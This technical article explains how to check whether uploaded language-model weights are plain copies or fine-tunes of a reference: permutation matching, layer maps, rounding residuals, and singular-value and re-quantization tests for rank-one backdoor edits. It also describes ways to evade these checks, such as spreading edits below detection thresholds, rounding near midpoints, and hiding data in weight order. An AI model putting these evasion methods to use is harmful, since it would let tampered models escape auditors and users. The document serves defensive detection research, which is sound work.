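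Even changes to Q and K can cancel out in QᵀK. Suppose someone swaps a query row and its corresponding key row in one head with a pair from another head. QᵀK adds up the contributions of all the heads, so it stays the same, as do the eigenvalues of QKᵀ, but the two heads now compute different attention weights. Doubling every entry of Q also changes the attention weights, but neither SELF nor GhostSpec would detect it, because both rescale the values before comparing them.

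The alignment methods can also report a strong relationship between models that compute different functions. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights, using two datasets. MDIR found a significant relationship only between models that started from the same weights, even when they learned from different data. This is correct for tracing where weights came from, but the related models had no training in common.

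A checker who uses an alignment method should therefore use the pairing it finds to subtract the tensors, rather than rely on its p-value. Every weight in the blocks that Zhu and colleagues retrained was new, yet most of the blocks still had p-values below 10⁻³²⁰. A block retrained to include a backdoor might well have a p-value just as low.

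## What matching shows on public checkpoints

In the public models that researchers have compared, fine-tuning left the neurons in their original order. A checker can therefore usually subtract a fine-tune from its base model without first searching for a permutation. If a supposedly plain copy does need a permutation, the uploader should be able to say which tool reordered the neurons.

### The order of neurons in fine-tuned models

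Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, six trained from scratch and 15 descended from those six. The models form 210 pairs, 69 of which are related.

The test relies on the neurons of a layer being interchangeable before training. Their starting weights are random and ordinary training treats them alike, so if two models started independently, neuron 17 of one is no more likely to match neuron 17 of the other than any other neuron. The simplest version measures how similar two models are, shuffles one model's neurons and stream coordinates, and measures again. If the similarity is higher in the original order than after any of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. A faster version pairs the rows of U by linear assignment and computes the rank correlation between that pairing and the original order. For unrelated models every pairing is equally likely, which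 gives an exact p-value without any shuffling. Fisher's method then combines the 32 layers' p-values into one.

All 69 related pairs got the lowest possible p-value in both versions of the test, 0.01 with shuffles and 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ with the faster version. These included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's 2 trillion. Comparing outputs was less reliable. The predictions of CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

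Zhu and colleagues also compared Llama 2 70B with Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral. The p-value was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while comparing Llama 2 70B with Llama 3.1 70B and with Palmyra-Fin, another model of the same size, gave 0.571 and 0.539. Miqu therefore shares an origin with Llama 2 and kept its neuron order. The test doesn't show which model was derived from the other, or whether both came from a third, so establishing that requires other evidence, such as release dates.

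Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so an average rank correlation of about 0.07 would push the combined p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. These p-values therefore don't show that every neuron stayed in place.

Comparing weights at fixed positions is a stricter test. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix, at the same positions in every model of the same shape. Llama 2 7B and one of its fine-tunes, Nous-Hermes, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Shuffling the neurons in one model would have brought the similarity of the feed-forward matrices close to zero. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on storing models in less space, also relies on fine-tuning leaving weights in the same positions. It subtracts each fine-tune's weights from the corresponding weights in its base model and finds that most of the differences are zero or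 close to it.

Merged models also keep the neuron order. Merging tools average several fine-tunes of one base model position by position, which only works if the parents' neurons line up. The publisher of Monarch-7B merged its three parents with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the sampled positions alone.

### Layers with different numbers

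Developers sometimes build a new model by deleting or repeating layers of an old one. The layer numbers in the two models' tensor names then no longer correspond, so a per-tensor diff compares the wrong layers.

SOLAR-10.7B's developers made its 48 layers by stacking the first 24 and the last 24 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers. Layer k of SOLAR comes from layer k of Mistral up to k = 24, and from layer k − 16 after that. If a checker paired the layers by name, the first 24 would look related, but the next eight would look new because they would be compared with the wrong layers. For example, layer 25 of SOLAR would be compared with layer 25 of Mistral, but it comes from layer 9. The last 16 would have no counterpart. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, which doesn't match layers, reported no match for SOLAR.

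To match layers between two models, Zhang and Goldstein compare a representative matrix, such as V, for every pair of layers. On SOLAR, their method MDIR recovered the layer arrangement that the developers had described. REEF, which compares activations, gave only a blurred pattern.

For the general case, they propose choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity that keeps both models' layers in order. If s(i, j) is the similarity of layer i in one model to layer j in the other, the best total for the first i and j layers is

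**M(i, j) = max{ M(i − 1, j), M(i, j − 1), M(i − 1, j − 1) + s(i, j) }**

This suits a model with deleted layers. It would fail on SOLAR because it uses each Mistral layer at most once, which leaves at least 16 of SOLAR's layers unmatched. For SOLAR, the checker should find the best Mistral match for each layer separately.

Zhu and colleagues match layers by running both models and comparing neurons' gate and up values. With the results for SOLAR added, and layers counted from 1, the maps are:

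| Model | Layers | Source | Source layers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | Llama 3.1 8B | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30–32 |
| Minitron 4B (depth-pruned) | 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–15, 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 32 | Llama 2 7B | All 32 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 48 | Mistral 7B | 1–24, then 9–32 |

The result for Llama 3.2 3B agrees with Meta's statement that it made the model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The matches are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues accepted a pair of layers only if its p-value was below 10⁻⁴, so chance alone would produce about 0.09 false matches on average among the 896 possible pairs.

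MDIR found a source in the larger model for all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Zhu and colleagues found sources for only 13, and MDIR agrees with them on all 13. The other three come from layers 24, 27 and 30 of the larger model, so failing to match a layer doesn't show that it is new.

Pruning also selects neurons within each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192. The kept neurons come from across the whole range, not just the first 8,192 rows. The residual stream also shrank, from 4,096 coordinates to 3,072. A checker has to identify which rows and columns pruning kept before subtracting the weights.

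Sometimes only some of a layer's tensors match. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues tested each tensor of its first block separately, along with the embedding:

| Tensor | p-value |
|---|---|
| E | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Q | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| K | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| V | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| O | 0.010 |
| G | 0.517 |
| U | 0.716 |
| D | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

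The value for O is weak evidence, since one of eight tests would come out that low by chance about 8% of the time. The last three lines are odd because each column of D belongs to a neuron whose other weights are in G and U, so there is little reason to inherit D without them. Perhaps the developers retrained G and U, or perhaps the names of these two matrices are swapped between the two models' files, in which case the test compared G with U both times. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this, but a checker could settle it by testing the swapped pairing.

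### Results on LeaFBench

LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting related models, has 149 model instances built from seven well-known base models, according to *SoK* (2025), the paper that introduced it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) lists system prompts and document retrieval among the variations. Neither changes any weights, so the benchmark has fewer than 149 distinct weight files.

MDIR classified every pair correctly, and would have done so with any p-value threshold from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵, so its score doesn't depend on a careful choice of threshold. Zhang and Goldstein also ran other methods on the benchmark. PDF, which compares how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer, was 99.6% accurate, and HuRef was 99.2% accurate. REEF was 89.2% accurate, and it found only 63.4% of the related pairs when false alarms were limited to 1%.

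Rotating the residual stream and changing the norm gains is enough to defeat HuRef, so its score suggests that few if any of the LeaFBench models are disguised. LeaFBench is therefore good evidence about ordinary derived models, but not about deliberately hidden ones.

Zhang and Goldstein also ran MDIR on 25 more models, including pruned and upcycled ones, and it identified every known relationship. One of them, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, is a mixture-of-experts model that its developers initialized from the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B. MDIR found no sign that its embedding and attention weights had been reordered.

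### When a reordering needs an explanation

Zhang and Goldstein write that transformations inside attention, such as reordering heads or mixing the rows of V, are the identity in almost all real cases, including every model in LeaFBench. This means that nothing has been reordered or mixed. Their statement doesn't cover feed-forward neurons, but Zhu and colleagues' 69 related pairs do.

There is also reason to expect this, because training makes small changes to weights in place, and fine-tunes like Khilar's change them far too little for two unrelated neurons to trade places. Rotations are unlikely because rotating the stream doesn't change the model's errors, so the gradient that guides training doesn't push in that direction. Zhang and Goldstein note that this argument isn't exact for AdamW, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately, but MDIR still gave very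 strong matches after trillions of further training tokens.

If someone describes an upload as a plain copy or an ordinary fine-tune, but its neurons are in a different order from the original's, the description is probably incomplete. The reordering alone is not evidence of a backdoor, since honest tools for conversion, quantization, pruning and leak tracing can also reorder weights. The checker should first see whether the pattern fits one of these tools. For example, the query and key rows are expected to be in a different order in a GGUF copy of a Llama-type model. After Bin Adil and Aamir restored the order of these rows, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

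A full-size 16-bit copy with shuffled feed-forward neurons and no record of any such tool fits none of these well. The checker can ask the uploader for the tool and its settings, then repeat the conversion on the reference. If the uploader gives no explanation, the checker can still undo the permutation and look at the residual difference, but a small residual deserves closer attention than it would in a copy with a normal history.

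An unchanged order does not show that the weights are unedited. Someone who edits a few thousand weights doesn't need to reorder the rest, and may avoid reordering them because it would attract attention.

### How common disguised models are

Nobody has published a count of disguised uploads. A survey could easily miss them, because a test that relies on the original order classifies a shuffled copy as unrelated.

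Zhu and colleagues also ran their matched test, which doesn't depend on the order, on their 21 public models. A disguised relative would have looked related in the matched test but unrelated in the others. The 141 pairs without a documented relationship looked unrelated in every test, so this sample probably contains no disguised relatives.

The sample is small and consists of well-known models. The other studies draw on much the same families, mainly Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They also take the true relationships from publishers' statements, but Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models named no parent. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. If someone checked 300 of them at random and found no disguised copy, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 29,000 repositories.

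Public disputes over copied models are another place to look for a disguise. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, write that some developers present copied weights as original work after light fine-tuning or obfuscation, but their introduction gives no example. Bin Adil and Aamir name three disputes and mention reordered weights in none of them:

- **Pangu Pro MoE (2025).** An anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving this model from Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied it. The evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer spread of attention weights, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Reordering a matrix doesn't change the spread of its entries, so this figure can't show whether anyone had moved them.
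- **Reflection-70B (2024).** Users compared its weights directly with those of other models and found that the developer's claims about it didn't hold up.
- **Llama3-V (2024).** This model turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Zhang and Goldstein, questions about rare ancient Chinese inscriptions helped to expose it.

Zhu et al. and Zhang and Goldstein don't name a public model with deliberately disguised weights either. This may be because such models are rare or because their disguises went undetected.

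## What remains after matching: rounding error, small edits and information in the order of weights

After the checker undoes the layout change and the transformation, how the candidate was made determines which remaining differences are suspicious. If a converter only reordered the weights and kept their number type, every difference should be exactly zero, so even one changed weight needs an explanation. If the converter rotated or quantized the weights, nearly every entry will differ slightly, and the checker has to look for an edit among the rounding errors.

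### Identical weights, slightly different outputs

A permuted copy can have a residual difference of zero and still give slightly different outputs. Computers round as they add, and the permutation changes the order of the additions. In bfloat16, for example, the representable numbers from 256 to 512 are 2 apart, and 257 rounds to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

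Wood and Stringer measured this drift by running original and randomly permuted models on 500 sentences from Wikipedia and comparing their predictions for every next token. The table gives averages over five permutations. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. Q8_0 is an 8-bit format in llama.cpp that users generally regard as almost lossless.

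| Model | KL divergence, permuted | Same top token, permuted | KL divergence, Q8_0 | Same top token, Q8_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.0006 | 98.75% | 0.0021 | 97.60% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0018 | 98.67% | 0.0010 | 98.43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0029 | 97.06% | – | – |

Permutation therefore disturbs the outputs about as much as mild quantization does. LLM.int8(), another 8-bit method, disturbed them much more, keeping the same top token at only 93.2% of positions for TinyLlama and 94.9% for Mistral. Even the small effect of permutation would soon change the generated text. If two equivalent copies of Mistral 7B disagree on the top token at 1.33% of positions, and each always picks its top token, their texts first differ after about 75 tokens on average.

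The checker can remove nearly all of this drift by running both models at higher precision. For TinyLlama, switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit arithmetic reduced the average KL divergence from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and the largest change in any logit from 2.3 to 0.0006. At 32 bits, the top tokens agreed everywhere. The effect of a real edit would not shrink this way, so a disagreement that persists at 32 bits is evidence that the function changed.

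### Rounding error from scaling and rotation

Rotating weights, or scaling them by anything other than a power of two, produces numbers that the file's format usually can't store exactly. In bfloat16, neighboring numbers between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ are 2ᵏ/128 apart. Rounding to the nearest one leaves an error of at most half that gap, and all errors within that limit are about equally likely, so the root mean square error is the gap divided by √12. That is 0.23% of a weight just above 2ᵏ and 0.11% of one just below 2ᵏ⁺¹. For normally distributed weights, the norm of the errors is about 0.17% of the tensor's norm.

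| What the converter did | Expected residual, as a share of the tensor's norm |
|---|---|
| Reordered weights or flipped signs | 0 |
| Scaled by powers of two | 0 |
| Rotated, then rounded once to 16-bit floating point with 11 significant digits | 0.02% |
| Rotated, then rounded once to bfloat16 | 0.17% |
| Rounded to bfloat16 after each of three steps | 0.29% |
| Rounded to 4 bits, with steps 0.4 times the weights' standard deviation | 12% |

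Independent errors add in squares, so three roundings give √3 times the error of one, not three times.

These errors are large compared with some real changes. A fine-tune as small as Khilar's, which changed matrices by 0.06 to 0.11% of their norm, would raise the residual of a rotated copy from 0.17% to between 0.18% and 0.20%. Someone who checked only the total residual could easily miss the fine-tune.

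Estimating the rotation also adds some error. Llama 3 8B has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 stream coordinates. If those coordinates are uncorrelated and about equally large, independent errors of 10% in the embedding should cause an error in the fitted rotation of roughly 0.1 × √(4096/(2 × 128,256)), or 1.3%. By the same estimate, rounding the embedding to bfloat16 causes an error of 0.02%, and using a 4-bit embedding causes about 1.5%.

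It also helps to look at the residual in both coordinate systems. If someone edited one weight before the rotation, undoing the rotation leaves one large entry. If they edited it afterwards, undoing the rotation can spread the change over a whole row, and the change appears as a single entry only when the checker rotates the reference instead. The residual's singular values are the same in both systems.

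### A rank-one edit under 4-bit rounding error

Singular values can reveal an edit that is invisible in the individual weights. Suppose a tool rounds a 4096 × 4096 matrix, whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, to 4 bits in steps of 0.008. This step is realistic for groups of 128 weights, where the largest weight is typically about 0.056, or seven steps. The rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.008/√12, or about 0.0023. Its Frobenius norm is 0.0023 × 4096, or about 9.5, compared with 82 for the weights.

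Suppose someone also added this edit before rounding:

**Δ = 0.5·abᵀ**

where a and b are vectors of length 1. This is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in its input, b, and changes the output in one direction, a. That would suit a backdoor. After RMSNorm, the input has a length of about 64 if the gains are near 1. If it points exactly along b, the edit adds a vector of length 32 to an output whose usual length is 82. An ordinary input has only about 1/64 of its length along b, so the edit adds about 0.5. Rounding changes the output by about 9.5 in either case.

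Deliberate edits are often approximately low-rank. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) notes that methods for changing a single fact in a model often build their updates from rank-one matrices. It also cites evidence that the edited information lies mostly in the top singular directions of the edited matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports inferring the new fact with high accuracy from the edited weights alone.

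In the example, the edit changes a typical weight by 0.00012, or 1/65 of a rounding step. It is still detectable after rounding because it pushes about 1.5% of the weights across a boundary between two codes, and each of those weights moves by a whole step. The total norm of the residual rises only from 9.46 to 9.47.

The largest singular value changes much more. Rounding error spreads its norm over 4,096 directions. If the errors are independent with standard deviation τ, the largest singular value of an n × n error matrix is close to 2τ√n, which here is 0.30. The edit concentrates its whole norm in one direction. According to random matrix theory, an edit of size e raises the largest singular value to about

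**e + τ²n/e, provided that e is greater than τ√n**

For e = 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.022/0.5, or 0.54. Between one error matrix of this size and another, the largest singular value varies by only about 0.0005, so 0.54 stands out clearly. The corresponding singular vectors also approximate a and b:

| Size of the edit | Largest singular value | Cosine similarity of recovered and true directions |
|---|---|---|
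| 0 | 0.296 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.296 | About 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.296 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.373 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 1.022 | 0.99 |

The threshold is τ√n, or about 0.15. An edit below this threshold leaves the largest singular value unchanged. At the threshold, the edit changes the output for its trigger direction by 0.15 × 64, or about 9.5, which is as much as rounding changes the output for any input. With bfloat16 instead of 4-bit rounding, the threshold falls to about 0.002.

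Testing particular directions can reveal smaller edits. Multiplying the residual by a given vector of length 1 produces a vector of length 0.148 from rounding alone, with a standard deviation of 0.0016. If an edit of size 0.06 responds to exactly that direction, the length rises to 0.160, seven standard deviations higher. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, and even among that many directions, chance alone would rarely produce a length more than five standard deviations from the mean. This is a reason to test the directions of individual tokens, as Khilar does.

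### When rounding errors aren't independent

The formulas assume independent errors of equal size, which quantization tools don't always produce. If one row has a step ten times as large as the others, its errors alone have a norm of about 1.5. A single row is a rank-one matrix, so an unedited copy would have a larger top singular value than the edited matrix in the example. The checker can correct for this by dividing each error by its own step, which is stored in the file, before computing singular values.

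GPTQ's adjustments from column to column make the errors correlated. Clipping also leaves a pattern because it can only shrink the largest weights. A small decoding mistake can look even more like an edit. If the checker's scales are 1% too low, the residual includes 1% of the matrix itself, so a singular value of 50 would appear as a rank-one edit of size 0.5. An error in the fitted rotation also leaves differences related to the original weights.

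For these reasons, the checker shouldn't rely on the theoretical value of 0.30 alone. It can get a better baseline by quantizing the reference with the same tool and computing the singular values of the residual. If the candidate's residual has a large singular value that this baseline lacks, the difference is worth investigating.

### Edits that stay below the threshold

Someone who knows about this test can hide an edit by spreading it over several directions. An edit with a total norm of 0.5, spread equally over 16 directions, has a singular value of 0.125 in each, which is below the threshold. An edit spread over a hundred directions at 0.14 each would have a norm of 1.4, almost three times that of the visible edit.

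An attacker could also spread the edit over layers. If 32 layers each contain a small edit that writes in the same direction of the residual stream, the effects can add up. The checker can place the 32 residuals side by side and compute the singular values of the combined matrix. For matrices like the one in the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.15 to about 0.06 per layer, but only if the edits share an output direction.

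An attacker can make an edit through rounding alone, because a weight almost halfway between two codes can be rounded either way with nearly the same error. If the attacker chose the direction for every weight within a tenth of a step of a midpoint, they could make a rank-one edit of size 3.3 without any error exceeding 0.6 steps. The file would pass a test that rejected only errors larger than one step, but a test of its singular values would detect the edit. If the attacker used only weights within 0.4% of a step of a midpoint, the edit would have a size of about 0.14 and pass both tests.

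### Tests on trained backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested a related method on backdoors that came from training. They subtracted each base model's O and D from the fine-tuned model's and took the top 20 singular directions of each difference. They then flagged any text that produced unusual activity along one of these directions in the running model. In eight of nine setups, this caught 93 to 100% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used for calibration. On models trained to forget a topic, it flagged 36 to 95% of responses about that topic.

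These results suggest that a few directions often contain much of what fine-tuning added. But the monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to identify the hidden behavior from the weights before anyone uses the trigger. They translated the top singular directions into ranked lists of words, using an estimate of how each direction affects the model's final layer. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the backdoor appeared in the top ten.

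Their experiments also show why matching should come first. One backdoor made Qwen3.5-4B talk about whales. When the researchers permuted the model's hidden units and rescaled them by powers of two, the best-ranked whale word fell from first to 101st. With a simpler way of translating directions into words, it fell from 28th to 2,032nd. The model still computed exactly the same function, and methods that compared outputs still ranked a whale word first. Undoing the permutation and scaling would restore the original weight difference exactly.

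A large singular value alone doesn't show that a change is malicious. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. In one version of the backdoor that switched off refusals, words related to refusal ranked as highly for the control as for the backdoored model, so the method had detected a change to refusals in general. The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data. In a large, legitimate fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the top directions might describe the legitimate part.

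Khilar found a similar problem when scoring how strongly a weight difference acts on each token. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method recovered all three triggers when it included a comparison to clean models, and none without it. The clean models also have to be comparable to the candidate. A detection threshold set for one learning rate flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of that rate. Rescaling the differences to a common size removed these false alarms.

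Thresholds may not carry over to other models either. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a measure of how unevenly a LoRA adapter's changes are distributed among a model's matrices. LoRA adapters are small files that store a fine-tune as low-rank matrices. The measure separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model (AUC 1.000, where 0.5 is chance), but its AUC was 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

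Khilar's adaptive attackers did even better. When they left the first 13 layers untrained and then filled them with harmless-looking changes, the method did not identify the trigger in any of 16 models. When they used random noise as the filling, all eight backdoors still worked perfectly. Penalizing the method's score during training also reduced recovery to zero, without weakening the backdoor.

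These attacks prevented the checker from reading the trigger, but they didn't make the changed weights match the reference. If a candidate is supposed to be a plain copy, the checker doesn't need to identify a trigger, since any difference beyond rounding shows that it isn't a plain copy. A candidate described as a fine-tune is harder to judge because its weights are expected to differ from the reference. None of the four tests hid the changes under 4-bit rounding error, so they don't confirm the thresholds calculated above.

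### How a flexible fit can absorb an edit

Matching can itself hide part of an edit. A search chooses the transformation that makes the residual smallest, so if the edit resembles an allowed transformation, the search will treat it as one. The table shows how much of a small edit in a random direction disappears when the checker fits a transformation to a single 4096 × 4096 matrix:

| Transformation fitted to this matrix alone | Free numbers | Share of the edit's squared size absorbed |
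|---|---|---|
| One scale per column | 4,096 | 0.02% |
| Rotation on one side | 8,386,560 | 50% |
| Separate rotations on both sides | 16,773,120 | 99.98% |
| Any invertible matrix on one side | 16,777,216 | 100% |

If the checker could fit any invertible matrix, it could turn the reference's matrix into any other invertible matrix, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of a match. Fitting also absorbs some rounding error. For example, fitting a one-sided rotation would reduce the expected 4-bit residual from 12% of the norm to about 8%. A residual smaller than the expected rounding error therefore suggests that the fit was too flexible.

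The main safeguard is to fit a transformation on some tensors and test it on others. The checker can estimate the residual stream's rotation from the embedding, then apply it unchanged to all the layers. In Llama 3 8B, the embedding has 525 million entries and the rotation has 8.4 million free parameters, so the fit absorbs only about 1.6% of a random edit to the embedding and none of an independent edit to other tensors.

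Within a layer, fitting M, the matrix between values and outputs, on V and then testing it on O gives similar protection. For each value head, M has 16,384 free numbers and V has 524,288 entries, so the fit absorbs about 3% of a random edit to V. If someone deliberately multiplied a head's values by some M and left O unchanged, the fit would absorb the whole edit to V, but O would fail the test.

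A second safeguard is to allow only the transformations that the named tool performs. If the uploader says that AWQ made the file, the checker should fit only scales between neighboring tensors, not rotations or neuron permutations. If the tool used a random Hadamard rotation built from a known matrix, the only unknowns are 4,096 signs. The checker can read them from the fitted rotation, build the exact matrix, and discard the fitted one along with its errors. If the fitted rotation isn't close to any such matrix, the uploader's description is wrong or incomplete.

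Statistical tests also have to account for the number of possibilities the search tried. Zhang and Goldstein's p-value does this with the factor d!, which is about 10¹³⁰²⁰ for d = 4,096. A checker who left it out would find matches between unrelated models.

### Re-quantizing the reference

The strongest safeguard for a quantized candidate is to repeat the rounding. The checker applies the proposed T to the reference, rounds the result using the scales stored in the candidate, and compares the integer codes. If the quantization tool rounds every weight to the nearest code, all the codes should agree, and rounding error cannot explain any that differ.

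In the 4096 × 4096 example, the edit of size 0.5 would change about 256,000 of the 16.8 million codes. Spreading it over many directions wouldn't help the attacker, because the checker no longer relies on singular values. The edit that escaped both earlier tests, in which the attacker chooses how to round weights near a midpoint, would still change about 70,000 codes.

The checker must repeat the intermediate steps of the original conversion. If the tool saved the rotated weights in bfloat16 before reducing them to 4 bits, a checker who skipped that step would find nearly 50,000 different codes even if no one had edited the weights. An error of 0.02% in the fitted rotation would cause about 7,000. These false differences occur only where a weight is very close to the boundary between two codes. The checker should therefore measure how far each changed weight is from the boundary, as well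 as count the changes, because errors this small can't change the code of a weight far from a boundary.

This method doesn't work directly for GPTQ, because GPTQ's codes often differ from the nearest ones. The checker has to repeat the whole procedure, which requires the calibration data. Liu and Tsai found with llama.cpp that small differences in calibration statistics can change many tensors. If the checker can't repeat the procedure exactly, the fallback is to compare singular values with those of an honest copy. Using the candidate's own scales also means trusting whoever chose them, so the checker should compute the scales the tool would normally choose and ask about any that differ.

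### Data in the order of the weights

A permuted copy can pass all these tests with a residual of zero and still contain information that the reference doesn't, because whoever made the copy could encode it in their choice among many equivalent orders of the weights. Matching restores the reference's order and so hides this information. Fernandez and colleagues used the order of the weights legitimately, to mark copies of LLaMA 7B, and stored 64 bytes in it, though it can hold much more.

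According to Wood and Stringer, the orders of the residual stream and the feed-forward neurons in Mistral 7B can hold about 714 kilobytes of data. TinyLlama can hold 173 kilobytes. GPT-OSS 20B can hold about 2.8 megabytes because each of its many experts has its own neurons to reorder. Wood and Stringer point out that malware samples from earlier research would fit. The data does nothing until a separate program reads it and acts on it. Their threat model assumes that such a program runs when the user loads the model.

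Data hidden in the order of a model's weights is unlikely to show up in the model's outputs or in an ordinary malware scan. When Wood and Stringer used all of Mistral 7B's capacity for such data to store an image file, the model's predictions drifted no more than under a random permutation. They also show that, with a suitable secret key, nobody could distinguish an order that carries data from a random one without seeing the original model. Someone who has the original can see at once that the order has changed, but not whether the new order carries data.

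A second random permutation of the weights destroys the data, and Wood and Stringer could no longer recover the image in their test. The new permutation has to cover both the residual stream and the neurons. An earlier defense that left the embeddings in place removed none of the data that Wood and Stringer had hidden in them by other methods. If the residual difference is zero, the user can run the reference instead.

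The checker should therefore report the recovered transformation as well as the residual, and whether a documented tool explains the transformation. For Mistral 7B, the permutations take up about 714 kilobytes when stored as compactly as possible, which is also how much data they can carry. The report should include scale factors and rotations too, because whoever chose them could have stored data in them the same way.
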